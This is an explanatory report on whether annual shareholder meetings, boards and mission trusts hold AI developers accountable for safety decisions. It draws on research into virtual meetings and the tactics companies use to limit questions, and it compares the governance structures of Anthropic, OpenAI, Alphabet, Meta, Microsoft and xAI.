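# How much accountability corporate governance forums provide for AI companies

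## What corporate governance forums are and who may speak in them

Corporate governance is the system of rules and bodies through which a company's owners choose and oversee the people who run it. In the United States, its main parts are the annual meeting, where shareholders vote, and the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and oversees the business. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each also have a body that picks directors with a public mission in mind. Anthropic's is a trust and OpenAI's is a nonprofit.

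Corporate governance forums matter to outsiders because AI developers make most of their safety decisions themselves. An outsider is anyone who is neither a manager nor a controlling owner of the company, whether or not they hold shares. A safety decision is a choice to train, release, delay, restrict or withdraw an AI system because of its risks. If a company releases a model that its own staff had judged risky, an outsider may want to know why, where they can ask, and whether anyone has to reply.

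### Four tests of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court or even a single journalist. This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. Bovens adopted it to find out whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone.

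Publishing information and consulting people before a decision do not meet this definition, even when companies do them in the name of accountability. Nobody in particular has to examine published information, and accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Scholars disagree over whether a forum also needs the power to punish. Bovens held that a sanction must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, since bad publicity counts as a sanction, and so does a penalty that somebody else imposes after the forum has exposed a failing.

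Bovens wrote about public authorities, which usually answer to forums such as parliaments and courts. A company's forums often admit only its owners, so for an outsider the matter of getting in comes first. Applied to a safety decision, the definition then yields four tests:

1. Access: can an outsider enter the forum, or at least put a question to it?
2. Information: must the company tell the forum what it decided and on what grounds?
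3. Answer: must somebody responsible for the decision reply to the question?
4. Consequence: can the forum, or someone acting on what it learns, do anything to the people who decided?

A forum can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a webcast that anyone may watch provides information but doesn't answer viewers' questions. A large investor who talks privately with a director may get an answer that no one else hears.

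### The annual meeting

Listed companies in the United States must hold a shareholder meeting every year. *How Shifting from In-Person to Virtual-Only Shareholder Meetings Affects Shareholders' Voice* (Schwartz-Ziv, 2021) divides these meetings into up to three parts. The only compulsory part is the presentation of proposals from management and shareholders, during which the company usually announces preliminary vote results. Executives may then give a business update on the company's performance. There may also be a question session, where managers and sometimes directors reply to shareholders.

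Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) set out a fairly typical agenda for Google's parent company. Shareholders were to elect ten directors, ratify the choice of auditor, enlarge an employee stock plan and cast an advisory vote on executives' pay. They were also to vote on shareholder proposals, all of which the board asked them to reject. A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder drafts and all shareholders vote on. These proposals are usually advisory, so the board may decline to act even if one passes. A federal rule, Rule 14a-8, has required listed companies to print qualifying proposals in the proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before the meeting. Shareholders do not vote on whether to release a model. The closest they come is voting for a proposal that requests, say, a report on the risks, or voting against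 a director they blame.

US companies customarily take questions at their annual meetings, although, as Schwartz-Ziv noted, the law does not require it. Companies that skipped or shortened the question session, including Home Depot in 2006, have been harshly criticized. Germany, Australia and Belgium make the session compulsory. Whether a US company answers questions at its annual meeting therefore depends mostly on its concern for its reputation. Questioners are mainly small investors and funds with partly social aims, such as union pension funds.

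The format affects what the rest of the audience can learn. At a physical meeting, shareholders typically queue at a microphone, and everyone hears the question even if the reply is evasive. At a virtual-only meeting, they type questions into a text box, and the company sees them and picks which to address. Delaware's corporation statute, which governs Anthropic and many other large US companies, allows a board to hold the meeting wholly online. The board must take reasonable steps to check who is attending and to give shareholders a reasonable opportunity to participate and vote, including the ability to read or hear the proceedings as they happen, but the statute does not mention questions.

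Alphabet's notice also shows who may take part. Holders of its Class A and Class B shares on 6 April 2026 could join the online meeting of 5 June with a 16-digit number. Everyone else, including owners of Class C shares, which carry no votes, could only watch on YouTube. Someone who bought a first share on 7 April would have had to wait for the 2027 meeting to take part. A shareholder can also give a place at the meeting to someone without shares, such as a scientist or a campaigner, by appointing them as a proxy holder or sending them to present a proposal.

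Most votes arrive before the meeting starts. Shareholders vote by internet, telephone or post, authorising a proxy, typically an officer of the company, to cast their votes as they direct. Brokers and vote-counting firms process those instructions, and the company receives running totals. Management therefore knows how much support each director and proposal has before it decides how to run the meeting, as Schwartz-Ziv stressed. Shareholders can change their votes until the polls close, but a speech from the floor comes too late to reach most voters. Asking a question at the meeting is therefore useful mainly for getting an answer on the public record.

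### Boards and their duties

Between annual meetings, the board has authority over management. Under the usual arrangement, as Anthropic described it when announcing its trust, shareholders elect the directors, may remove them, and may sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties. Those duties require directors to act with care and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Only shareholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue. A member of the public harmed by an AI system may have some other legal claim against the company, but cannot sue its directors for breaching these duties.

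Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to help its board oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that holds governance rights over OpenAI's for-profit company. Its Safety and Security Committee is responsible for safety practices across all of OpenAI. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has joined it.

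By the four tests, a board is a strong forum for its own members. Directors can demand documents, question the people who decided to release a model, and dismiss the chief executive. They do this in private, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses or is required to disclose. Alphabet reports that it talks with shareholders throughout the year about subjects including risk oversight and passes their views on to the board. Under Bovens's distinction, this is consultation unless the directors must also justify their actions to those shareholders.

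### Who chooses the directors

Directors judge the managers, so it matters a good deal who picks the directors. In the simplest case, each share carries one vote. Dual-class shares, which Fortune (2026) described as common among US technology firms, give some shares, usually the founders', more votes than others. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the company has 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes, which is a majority once *f* passes one eleventh, or about 9%. A founder with 10% of the shares has 52.6% of the votes and can defeat a motion that every other shareholder supports, since their votes total only 47.4%. Analysts therefore often calculate the unaffiliated vote, which counts only shareholders who are not founders or other insiders. It is a useful measure of opinion but has no legal force of its own.

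Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is an extreme case. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's expected share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%, so a proposal backed by every other shareholder would get less than 18%. Nearly all of his votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and whose holders elect a majority of the board on their own. SpaceX is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, which excuse such companies from certain requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors. SpaceX said it intended to use exemptions.

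Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company also depart from the usual model because they are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would become the most valuable public benefit corporation. The form gives directors legal room to delay a model even if doing so reduces revenue. But it gives the public no vote, and Anthropic conceded when it announced its trust that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

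Both companies have therefore moved the choice of directors to a body with a mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of stock and elects most of the board. On matters that go to shareholders generally, the founders have 50.1% of the votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints all the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows the restructuring, adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, though others can also remove them. Either body can impose a serious consequence on a board that neglects safety. But the public does not elect the members of either body, and under the arrangements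 Anthropic announced, the trustees elect their own successors.

As of December 2026 the six companies stand as follows.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Can the public buy shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands | Yes, since November 2026 |
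| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | Not on a stock exchange |
| Alphabet | Conventional corporation with dual-class shares | Class A and Class B shareholders, every year; the founders hold most of the ten-vote Class B shares | Yes |
| Meta | Conventional corporation with dual-class shares | Shareholders, every year, under a structure that has long given Mark Zuckerberg most of the votes | Yes |
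| Microsoft | Conventional corporation with one vote per share | Shareholders, every year | Yes |
| xAI | Subsidiary of SpaceX, a Texas corporation with dual-class shares | SpaceX, whose own board Elon Musk has the votes to elect | Only by buying SpaceX shares, since June 2026 |

Several of these entries are recent and may not last. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. Up to a fifth of Anthropic's offering was for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Many ordinary people may therefore have gained a right to attend its annual meetings, though it has yet to hold one as a listed company. AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement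 in June that it had filed confidentially for an offering. In *AI*, a commentary from late November, Parekh (2026) expected the listing in 2027. Until OpenAI lists, an outsider cannot buy a share on an exchange and bring a question to a shareholder meeting. Parekh also described merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla, which could leave Musk with about 74% of the votes in the combined company. Fortune reported in October that Meta responded with a new class of stock when Zuckerberg warned that he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions.

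People who study or run these companies disagree about where the public should look for accountability. Critics of annual meetings say companies avoid questions through voice-limiting methods, which are rules or practices that reduce what shareholders can ask or learn. Defenders of online meetings say the format widens access, and Alphabet said it adopted the format to offer shareholders a consistent experience wherever they are. Anthropic has argued for mission guardians, which are bodies charged with the public benefit. It argues that when a technology may seriously harm people who have no dealings with the company, such a body will serve them better than shareholders would. Others say disputes over what a company owes its shareholders should be settled under state corporate law and by the courts.

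## The case that companies use meeting rules to avoid questions

Warner Music Group's online annual meeting on 3 March 2026 lasted 7 minutes and 31 seconds, and the audience heard from no shareholders. Schwartz-Ziv opens the April 2026 version of the study with this example. The host said there appeared to be "no germane questions", which could mean that shareholders had sent none or that the company had judged their questions irrelevant. Only the company sees submitted questions, so nobody outside it can tell which happened.

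Warner is an awkward example because its shareholders had little to decide. Warner Music Group's *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2026) listed only the election of eleven directors and the choice of auditor. The investment firm Access Industries controls the company through Class B shares, which carry twenty votes each and about 98% of all votes, so other shareholders may have seen no point in asking anything. They do not seem to have been content, though nobody asked the board in public about the votes against Val Blavatnik, a director and the son of Access's founder. Warner Music Group's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) put those votes at 79.7 million, which is about 1% of the total but about two-thirds of the votes from the ordinary Class A shares, if all the Class B votes went in his favour.

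Critics of annual meetings argue that companies are most evasive when shareholders are unhappy. If so, annual meetings are least likely to produce answers when outsiders most want them. *Can You Hear Me Now?*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, makes the related argument that the right to question a board matters most under pressure, such as during a crisis or after a governance failure.

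### Finding the questions nobody heard

A transcript of an online meeting contains only the questions that the company chose to address. To find the others, Schwartz-Ziv obtained 767 questions that two individual investors, John Chevedden and James McRitchie, had sent to virtual-only meetings between March 2020 and June 2021. Companies answered 287 of them, or 37.4%.

Both men are well known to company lawyers. Smith (2026), an adviser at the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of investors that files shareholder proposals, credits them with thousands of proposals on corporate governance. People often call such investors "gadflies", and researchers disagree about their value. Schwartz-Ziv cites one study that concluded that gadflies on average destroy shareholder value with ill-informed proposals, and another that credited them with contributing significantly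 to how companies are run. Other shareholders seem to take these two fairly seriously. Between 2016 and 2020, the two men's proposals won average support of 38% and 39%, compared with 29% for everyone else's.

Schwartz-Ziv reproduced the questions they sent to five of the 60 companies in the sample. The travel company Booking Holdings answered eight of nine, and disclosed in one answer that only 25 shareholders had logged in. The hardware chain Lowe's answered two of eleven, and McDonald's answered none of seven. Some of the unanswered questions were pointed, such as whether Lowe's directors had taken private jets to board meetings. Others had little to do with accountability, including one about what practices shareholders should follow when shopping at Lowe's.

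The two men could not always submit their questions to a meeting. The study counts 199 attempts, of which 156 succeeded.

### Four ways to limit what shareholders ask

Ignoring a submitted question is one of the four voice-limiting methods in the study. Schwartz-Ziv measured the other three using transcripts and recordings of 2,513 online and in-person meetings held between July 2017 and June 2023.

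A company may have its own representative read out shareholders' questions. The representative can shorten or soften the wording, and the shareholder cannot challenge a poor reply. Shareholders spoke for themselves at about 9% of the meetings that took questions.

A company may also accept only questions about items on the ballot, so a safety question is clearly in order only if the ballot includes a safety proposal. At 92.7% of meetings, no shareholder had put a proposal on the ballot, and 51.1% had only the standard items: electing directors, approving the auditor and an advisory vote on pay. At a meeting with only these items, a shareholder who wanted to know why the company had released a risky product would have to frame this as a question about a director or an executive's pay.

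Finally, a company may announce only whether each item passed or failed, without giving the count. It must publish the official figures within four business days of knowing them, but the meeting is usually over by then. If a third of the votes went against a director, for example, shareholders who have not been told cannot ask why. The delay may also make journalists less interested.

| Method | How common it was | Average opposition to directors where companies used it | Average opposition where they did not |
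|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a submitted question | 62.6% of the 767 questions | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Reading out questions for shareholders | About 91% of meetings that took questions | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Accepting only questions about ballot items | 11.8% of meetings | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| Announcing only whether items passed | 79.3% of meetings | 6.3% | 4.4% |

Reading out questions and withholding the counts were normal practice, so a company that does either is not necessarily hiding anything. Companies that were more open than most in these two respects tended to have more contented shareholders.

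Physical meetings have become more restrictive too. After September 2021, they were 13.7 percentage points more likely than before the pandemic to limit questions to items on the ballot, and 12.9 points less likely to let shareholders ask their own questions.

### The link with dissent

For each method, opposition to directors was higher at the companies that used it. At companies that ignored a question from Chevedden or McRitchie, an average of 6.6% of votes had gone against directors, compared with 3.8% at companies that answered. Both figures are low, as was the 5.8% average for the whole sample. Directors averaged less than half the votes at only two companies, so "dissent" here mostly means a modest protest that doesn't threaten any director's seat. The study also uses the total vote, so it would have counted Warner, where opposition averaged about 0.3%, among the companies with the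 most satisfied shareholders. At companies with dual-class shares, the founders' votes can hide considerable discontent in the same way.

Companies with unhappy shareholders may differ from others in size, or receive different questions. Schwartz-Ziv therefore ran a regression that compares questions on the same topic, often in identical words, sent to different companies, and adjusts for each company's size, debt, profits and share performance. A company whose directors had 7.3 percentage points more support (one standard deviation, or typical spread, in the sample) was about 6.7 points more likely to answer. That is an increase of nearly a fifth over the average chance of an answer, 37.4%, and it is statistically significant at the 1% level.

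In the regressions, companies with higher support were also less likely to use the other methods. The same rise in support was linked to a 1.7 percentage point drop in the likelihood that a company would limit questions to items on the ballot, which averaged 11.8%. These links also held when Schwartz-Ziv controlled for features of each company's governance, such as dual-class shares.

The evidence on ignored questions is weaker than the headline result suggests. The study has a second measure of dissent, which is whether support for any ballot item was in the lowest fifth for items of its kind. By that measure, three of the methods were still more common at companies facing dissent, but the regression showed no significant link between dissent and ignored questions. In both versions of this regression, companies whose shares had beaten the market were significantly more likely to answer questions,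 although Schwartz-Ziv concluded that financial results had no consistent relation to the four methods. All the variables in the main regression, including the topic of the question, together explain only about a tenth of the variation in which questions were answered.

The order of events supports the critics, since the company has seen most of the votes before the meeting starts. It may know, for example, that a tenth of them were cast against its chair. It can then decide which questions to read out, whether to restrict the topics and whether to give the exact vote count. Shareholders who voted in advance cannot have been reacting to how the company handled questions at that meeting, although they may have remembered the previous year's.

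The timing doesn't prove that companies are avoiding questions, however. Unhappy shareholders probably send more questions. In the 2020 season, online meetings with a shareholder proposal on the ballot received 19 questions on average, compared with 2 at those without one. If companies set aside the same few minutes regardless, a smaller share of questions will be answered when shareholders are unhappy, even if nobody is screening out critics. Schwartz-Ziv could not adjust for this, because companies rarely disclose how many questions they receive.

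Crowding is a poor explanation for withholding vote counts, since reading out a percentage takes hardly any longer than saying that an item passed. On average, 20.7% of companies announced exact figures, and those with a badly supported item on the ballot were 3.7 percentage points less likely to do so. This effect is small, but it is probably better evidence of evasion than the larger effect for ignored questions. Schwartz-Ziv still inferred the motive from the pattern of votes, without evidence from inside the companies about why they chose their rules.

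### Shorter meetings and unanswered topics

Companies that limited questions to matters on the ballot addressed 1.32 fewer questions than similar companies, spent 2.03 fewer minutes on questions, and held meetings that were 6.74 minutes shorter. The averages were only 1.77 questions and 3.26 minutes, so these differences amount to most of an average question session. Among physical meetings, those with the limit were about 13 minutes shorter.

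A lack of questions from shareholders cannot fully explain the short sessions in this sample, because Chevedden and McRitchie had sent questions that the companies passed over. Companies that answered one of their questions answered an average of 3.24 more questions in total. Schwartz-Ziv reported this as a 183% increase. Ervine (2026), in *VSMs*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, remarked that the percentage "sounds wild" when it amounts to about three more questions. The answered question itself counts towards the total, but this explains only a minority of the difference. The rest suggests that some companies are generally willing to take questions while others are not.

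Companies most often avoided questions about the meeting itself. When Chevedden and McRitchie asked how many questions shareholders had submitted, they got an answer 13% of the time. The figure was 22% for questions about vote results and 31% for questions about how many shareholders were attending. Companies answered 79% of questions about acquisitions and 56% of those about financial performance. Even within a single meeting, a question about vote results was 18 percentage points less likely than other questions to get an answer.

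A shareholder whose question goes unanswered doesn't know how many questions the company received or how many other people asked the same thing. Outsiders would need this information to notice any filtering. Without it, the company can answer one easy question and present it as the only one it received.

The sample gives little direct guidance on safety decisions because none of its 20 topics is product safety or artificial intelligence. Companies answered 36% of the questions on environmental, social and governance matters and 56% of those on research and development, but there were only 11 and 18 such questions, respectively. Only the record of the AI companies' own meetings can show whether they treat questions about AI risk better or worse than questions about, say, share buybacks.

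### Remote venues and complaints from left and right

Researchers suspected companies of avoiding shareholders well before meetings moved online. Li and Yermack (2016), in *Evasive shareholder meetings*, studied where and when companies held their annual meetings. When a company moved its meeting far from headquarters, its shares tended to do markedly worse than the market over the next six months, and it tended to announce earnings below expectations over the following year. They concluded that managers with private bad news appear to choose remote places to discourage scrutiny by shareholders, analysts and the press. Investors did not recognize the warning, since share prices barely moved when companies disclosed the location.

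This evidence is useful because the bad news came out afterwards, so managers could have known about it when they chose the venue but shareholders could not. Li and Yermack also found that fewer shareholders voted when companies held meetings at unusual hours, even though most voting takes place electronically in the weeks before. An inconvenient meeting may therefore reduce voting even among shareholders who were never going to attend.

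Companies' calls with financial analysts follow a similar pattern. In one study that Schwartz-Ziv cites, companies that called on analysts with more favourable recommendations later had worse earnings surprises. In another, managers were more likely to avoid answering when performance was weak. Schwartz-Ziv's policy recommendations note that analysts on these calls at least ask their questions aloud themselves, unlike most shareholders at annual meetings.

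People who regularly attend shareholder meetings give similar accounts. For *U.S. activists complain that virtual shareholder meetings let companies silence them*, DiNapoli and Kerber (2020) interviewed Justin Danhof of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank. The center owned a few shares in each of about 150 companies so that it could question their executives. During the 2020 season, Danhof and his representatives took questions to 27 online meetings, on matters such as companies' dealings with China and restrictions on financing gun makers, and got answers at 13. Danhof called the sessions "a joke" and said his success rate had been much higher when he could sit near a microphone or in the chief executive's line of sight.

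Investors with different aims had the same complaint. Friends Fiduciary, which invests about $480 million according to Quaker values, asked the drug maker AbbVie whether it would raise prices during the pandemic. It got no answer at the meeting or after posting the question on social media. The online marketplace eBay declined to name the directors who had missed its meeting. According to DiNapoli and Kerber, New York State's pension fund voted against directors on the governance committees of AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway because the companies had restricted participation. Companies that treat questioners poorly can therefore face protest votes, though this depends on a large investor deciding to act.

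An eBay spokeswoman said the company had concentrated on questions more relevant to its business out of fairness to other shareholders. AT&T said that having its own staff read out statements on behalf of people presenting proposals let it deal with the votes efficiently and move on. Lawrence Elbaum, a lawyer who often works for companies facing activists, said investors can write to a company any day of the year. Companies can choose whether to answer those letters publicly. Activists told DiNapoli and Kerber that public pressure works better, and pointed to ExxonMobil, which produced a report on climate change in 2018 after shareholders won a vote at its 2017 meeting.

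The complaints have continued since the pandemic. American Banker's *Shareholders lament the rise of virtual annual meetings* (2025) described the meeting of Truist, a large US bank, where the formal business took four minutes. The chief executive then gave a six-minute overview and answered one question, about the profits that AI might bring. Some shareholders told the newspaper that companies had cut off their phone line while they were halfway through presenting a proposal. Sanford Lewis, a lawyer who represents people filing proposals, said he was at first excited by the idea of shareholders tuning in to hear both sides. He said some companies had since gone from letting shareholders present remotely to asking for a recording, or for a written statement that the company would read out itself, and he now wonders whether such an event is "even a meeting".

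Schwartz-Ziv also surveyed ICCR members between 2022 and 2024 and reported 51 responses. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents gave an average of 9.25 to the statement that companies can avoid critical questions more easily online, and 8.08 to the statement that they expected avoidance especially when support for directors was low. The result of a further question, asked only in 2024, is hard to interpret. Its printed scale runs from 1 for yes to 10 for no, so the average of 7.31 leans towards no, but Schwartz-Ziv read it as agreement.

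None of these witnesses is neutral, since they all want more time to speak at meetings and ICCR's members file proposals themselves. Danhof also gave no figures for his earlier success in person. Their testimony still has some value because people who want opposite things from companies describe the same treatment, which is hard to explain by companies' distaste for one side's politics.

### How far two questioners can stand for everyone

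The evidence on ignored questions comes from two men, 60 companies and fifteen months of a pandemic. Each of these limits matters.

Chevedden and McRitchie chose which companies to question, and they often sent the same list of questions to several. About a fifth of their classified questions were about the meeting itself, the subject companies were least willing to address. Excluding those questions raises the response rate to roughly 43%. A shareholder with a single well-prepared question about the business might therefore have a somewhat better chance of getting an answer than the average of 37.4% suggests.

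Schwartz-Ziv replies that other shareholders did not do much better, and puts the response rate for all questions at 42.1%. The figures in the supporting footnote give about 46%. Online meetings hosted by Broadridge, the largest supplier of the technology, received an average of 4.20 questions in the 2020 season, and companies addressed an average of 1.93 at the Broadridge meetings that have transcripts. The footnote gives 42.1% as the rate for Chevedden and McRitchie alone at such meetings, so the main text may cite their rate by mistake. On either figure, the two men did only slightly worse than everyone else, and companies left more than half of all questions unanswered.

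Companies are also unlikely to have avoided the questions because they recognized the two men as nuisances. In about 95% of cases, the company did not know who had sent the question. The results were almost the same without the 20 questions for which the men recorded that they had identified themselves.

However, a similar average response rate doesn't show that the link with dissent holds elsewhere, because companies could answer 46% of questions overall without being less forthcoming when shareholders are unhappy. Only the two men's questions provide evidence on that link, and none was asked after June 2021.

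The pandemic makes the sample unusual in other ways. More than a quarter of the classified questions concerned Covid-19, which companies may have found hard to answer in the spring of 2020. DiNapoli and Kerber reported that some companies had moved their meetings online at short notice and had technical trouble, so not every unanswered question was deliberately avoided. The evidence on the other three methods does not have this weakness, because it covers far more companies and runs until June 2023, when all three were still more common at online meetings than before the pandemic.

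Companies could settle much of the argument by publishing every question they receive, which US rules do not require. Schwartz-Ziv recommends requiring this, and requiring companies to disclose how they select questions and how much time they allow for them. Ideally, companies would also post written answers on their websites to any questions left unanswered at the meeting. Ervine notes that McRitchie wants similar changes, including recordings and transcripts of every meeting. There seems to be an audience for recordings. Tesla put videos of its 2019 and 2020 meetings on YouTube, and by February 2021 they had about 0.5 million and 3.2 million views, respectively.

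## The case for online meetings, and why the studies disagree

Companies that hold their annual meetings online usually say that more shareholders can attend and that the meetings cost less. *Virtual Shareholder Meetings* (Brochet, Chychyla and Ferri, 2021) collected these explanations from two decades of proxy statements. The restaurant chain Denny's said that only three small shareholders had regularly come to its physical meetings, which needed 15 to 20 extra staff and contractors. Clean Energy Fuels, which supplies natural gas for vehicles, averaged 12 shareholders at its physical meetings and 57 online. Some early adopters reported that an online meeting cost a tenth of what they used to spend on rooms, staff and catering.

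These examples may not be typical. Only a third of the 426 companies that moved their meetings online before the pandemic gave a reason. Nobody has attendance data for a large sample, so the attendance figures come from companies that chose to publish them.

The defenders still have a good point about access. A shareholder who would never fly across the country to ask one question can type it at home, often anonymously. Denny's said that anonymity lets people ask tough questions they would hesitate to ask face to face. The legal scholars Nili and Shaner (2020) presented the format as a path toward shareholder democracy in *Virtual Annual Meetings*. Most large and regional US banks have kept their meetings online, and American Banker reported that they consider the format more efficient, more accessible and better for the environment. Critics are less sure about efficiency. The ICCR members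 whom Schwartz-Ziv surveyed rated the efficiency of online meetings 5.31 out of 10 on average in 2022, but 3.14 in 2024.

Virtual-only meetings were rare until the pandemic. Delaware has allowed them since 2000, but Brochet and colleagues found only 285 in 2019. Among the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, Schwartz-Ziv found that 8.3% of meetings were virtual-only before the pandemic, 85.1% during it and 70.7% between September 2021 and June 2023. In *Partisan Politics and Annual Shareholder Meeting Formats*, Yermack and Li (2024) found almost the same pattern among 1,500 companies up to May 2024.

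Other countries have mostly gone back to physical meetings or never stopped holding them. The *Proxy Season Global Briefing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reported that investors could attend almost all annual meetings in person in the UK, France, Japan and several other large markets, and that North America was increasingly an outlier. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 1* (Glass Lewis, 2026) reported little change worldwide the following year.

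### Before and after the move online

Before the pandemic, companies went online by choice. Brochet and colleagues had transcripts for 794 of these online meetings, which lasted 15.3 minutes on average, compared with 46.9 minutes for 1,887 physical meetings. Only 21.7% of the online meetings included a question from a shareholder, compared with 49.2% of the physical ones. The companies that met in person were much larger, so Brochet and colleagues also compared companies of similar size, and the gap narrowed to 22.0% versus 39.8%. But among meetings that had any questions, online and physical meetings had about the same number. The online questions were also markedly more negative, judging by a count of positive and negative words.

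The pandemic then forced companies to meet online, which allowed a better test. Brochet and colleagues compared 145 companies that met in person in 2019 and online in 2020 with 129 that met online in both years. The pandemic's general effects on meetings should appear in both groups, so a change only among the companies that switched points to the online format. Those companies were no less likely than before to take a question. They took about as many questions as before, or somewhat more by one test, and the questions were again shorter and more negative.

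Brochet and colleagues concluded that companies that chose to meet online saw the annual meeting as a formality to get through efficiently. Those companies dropped or shortened their business presentations, while companies that the pandemic forced online did not. On this view, a silent online meeting mostly reflects the kind of company that holds it, and worries about shareholders' rights are overstated.

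They also argued that companies were not filtering out hostile questions. If companies had been, the questions read out online should have been friendlier, the hardest should have been left until last so that time would run out, and executives' answers should have been shorter. They found none of this in the transcripts. This is decent evidence against heavy filtering, but the transcripts contain only the questions that companies let through. If anonymity brings in many more hostile questions, a company could discard most of them and still read out a harsher set than it used to hear at in-person meetings.

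Brochet and colleagues tried to rule this out by estimating how many questions companies ignored. They calculated that companies answered an average of 4.8 questions at online meetings in 2020. Broadridge reported that shareholders had submitted an average of about four, so Brochet and colleagues inferred that companies were answering roughly every question. But a company can't answer more questions than it receives, so the two averages must describe different meetings. The transcripts come disproportionately from large companies, which probably receive more questions. Schwartz-Ziv's count for Broadridge meetings suggests that companies answered fewer than half.

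They also thought it implausible that a company would falsely claim to have no questions, because anyone who had sent one would complain loudly. But a company can avoid that problem by saying it has no "germane" questions, as Warner's host did.

Brochet and colleagues suggested that Chevedden and McRitchie's response rate was low because many companies limit each shareholder to one or two questions, and the two men sent several at a time. This may well account for some of the unanswered questions, but it doesn't readily explain why companies with less contented shareholders answered fewer of them.

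They attribute the meetings without questions to a few local shareholders who used to attend and ask something, but stopped taking part when meetings moved online. At 28 companies that had no questions online, earlier physical meetings had averaged 1.45 questions. If they are right, management did nothing underhand, but everyone else still lost the chance to hear those questions and the answers.

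### Separating the format from the company

In Schwartz-Ziv's simplest comparison, companies answered an average of 4.1 questions at physical meetings and 2.3 at online ones. This seems to support critics of online meetings, but the companies that met in person may have been larger or more prominent, and might have attracted more questions in any format.

To deal with this, Schwartz-Ziv matched physical meetings with online meetings at similar companies. A statistical model estimated how likely each company was to meet online, based on its profitability, recent share performance, market value, assets and ratio of book value to market value. Schwartz-Ziv then paired physical and online meetings with similar estimated probabilities and dropped the rest, which left 211 pairs. If two companies each had an estimated 60% chance of meeting online, and one did while the other met in person, any difference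 between their meetings is more likely to come from the format.

| Average per meeting | All physical meetings | All online meetings | Matched physical meetings | Matched online meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Minutes spent on questions | 10.1 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| Total length in minutes | 38.2 | 20.2 | 37.4 | 27.2 |

The average number of questions at online meetings rises from 2.3 to 4.0 after matching, because the companies left in the comparison are more like those that met in person. The remaining gap of half a question is not statistically significant. The two studies therefore agree that most of the original gap seems to come from the type of company. After September 2021, the gap was gone even without matching, with an average of 3.45 questions at in-person meetings and 3.56 at online ones.

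The difference in time is harder to explain away. Schwartz-Ziv's matched companies spent 10.8 minutes on questions in person and 6.9 online, or about 2.4 minutes per question against 1.7. Brochet and colleagues attribute shorter sessions to the way people write. In their full sample, questions averaged 60 words online and 92 in person, while answers were about the same length. But reading out 32 fewer words saves only about 13 seconds, roughly a third of the difference per question. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different meetings.

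Some of the remaining time may be spent on people walking to a microphone, and some is probably spent on follow-up questions, which are harder to ask online. In the matched pairs, shareholders asked their own questions at about 70% of physical meetings and 10% of online ones. An outsider asking why a company released a risky model would probably need to follow up, since the company can easily respond at first with general assurances about safety.

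Matching adjusts only for the characteristics in the model, which do not include how many questions shareholders sent or how much the chief executive enjoys debate. There is also less evidence from recent years, with only 35 of the pairs coming from after September 2021. The difference in time was larger in those pairs, at 12.6 minutes against 5.8, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

### Why companies choose to meet online

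Brochet and colleagues compared 911 online meetings from before the pandemic with physical meetings at companies of similar size. Companies with poor share performance, bad press, lawsuits, several shareholder proposals or a contentious vote ahead were no more likely to meet online, which suggests that companies were not choosing the format to escape scrutiny. Technology companies were more likely to meet online, and so were companies that often spoke at investor conferences and published forecasts.

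Investors did not seem alarmed either. On average, share prices barely reacted when a company filed the proxy statement announcing an online meeting. But prices fell at companies that few analysts followed, perhaps because their investors had fewer other ways to learn about the business.

Schwartz-Ziv studied S&P 500 companies between 2018 and 2023 and found that each additional shareholder proposal made an online meeting about one percentage point more likely. The effect is small. A company with ten proposals would be about ten points more likely to meet online than one with none, while the pandemic raised the likelihood by more than seventy points. When Schwartz-Ziv compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate fell to 0.7 points and was significant only at the 10% level. Profits and share returns did not predict whether a company met online.

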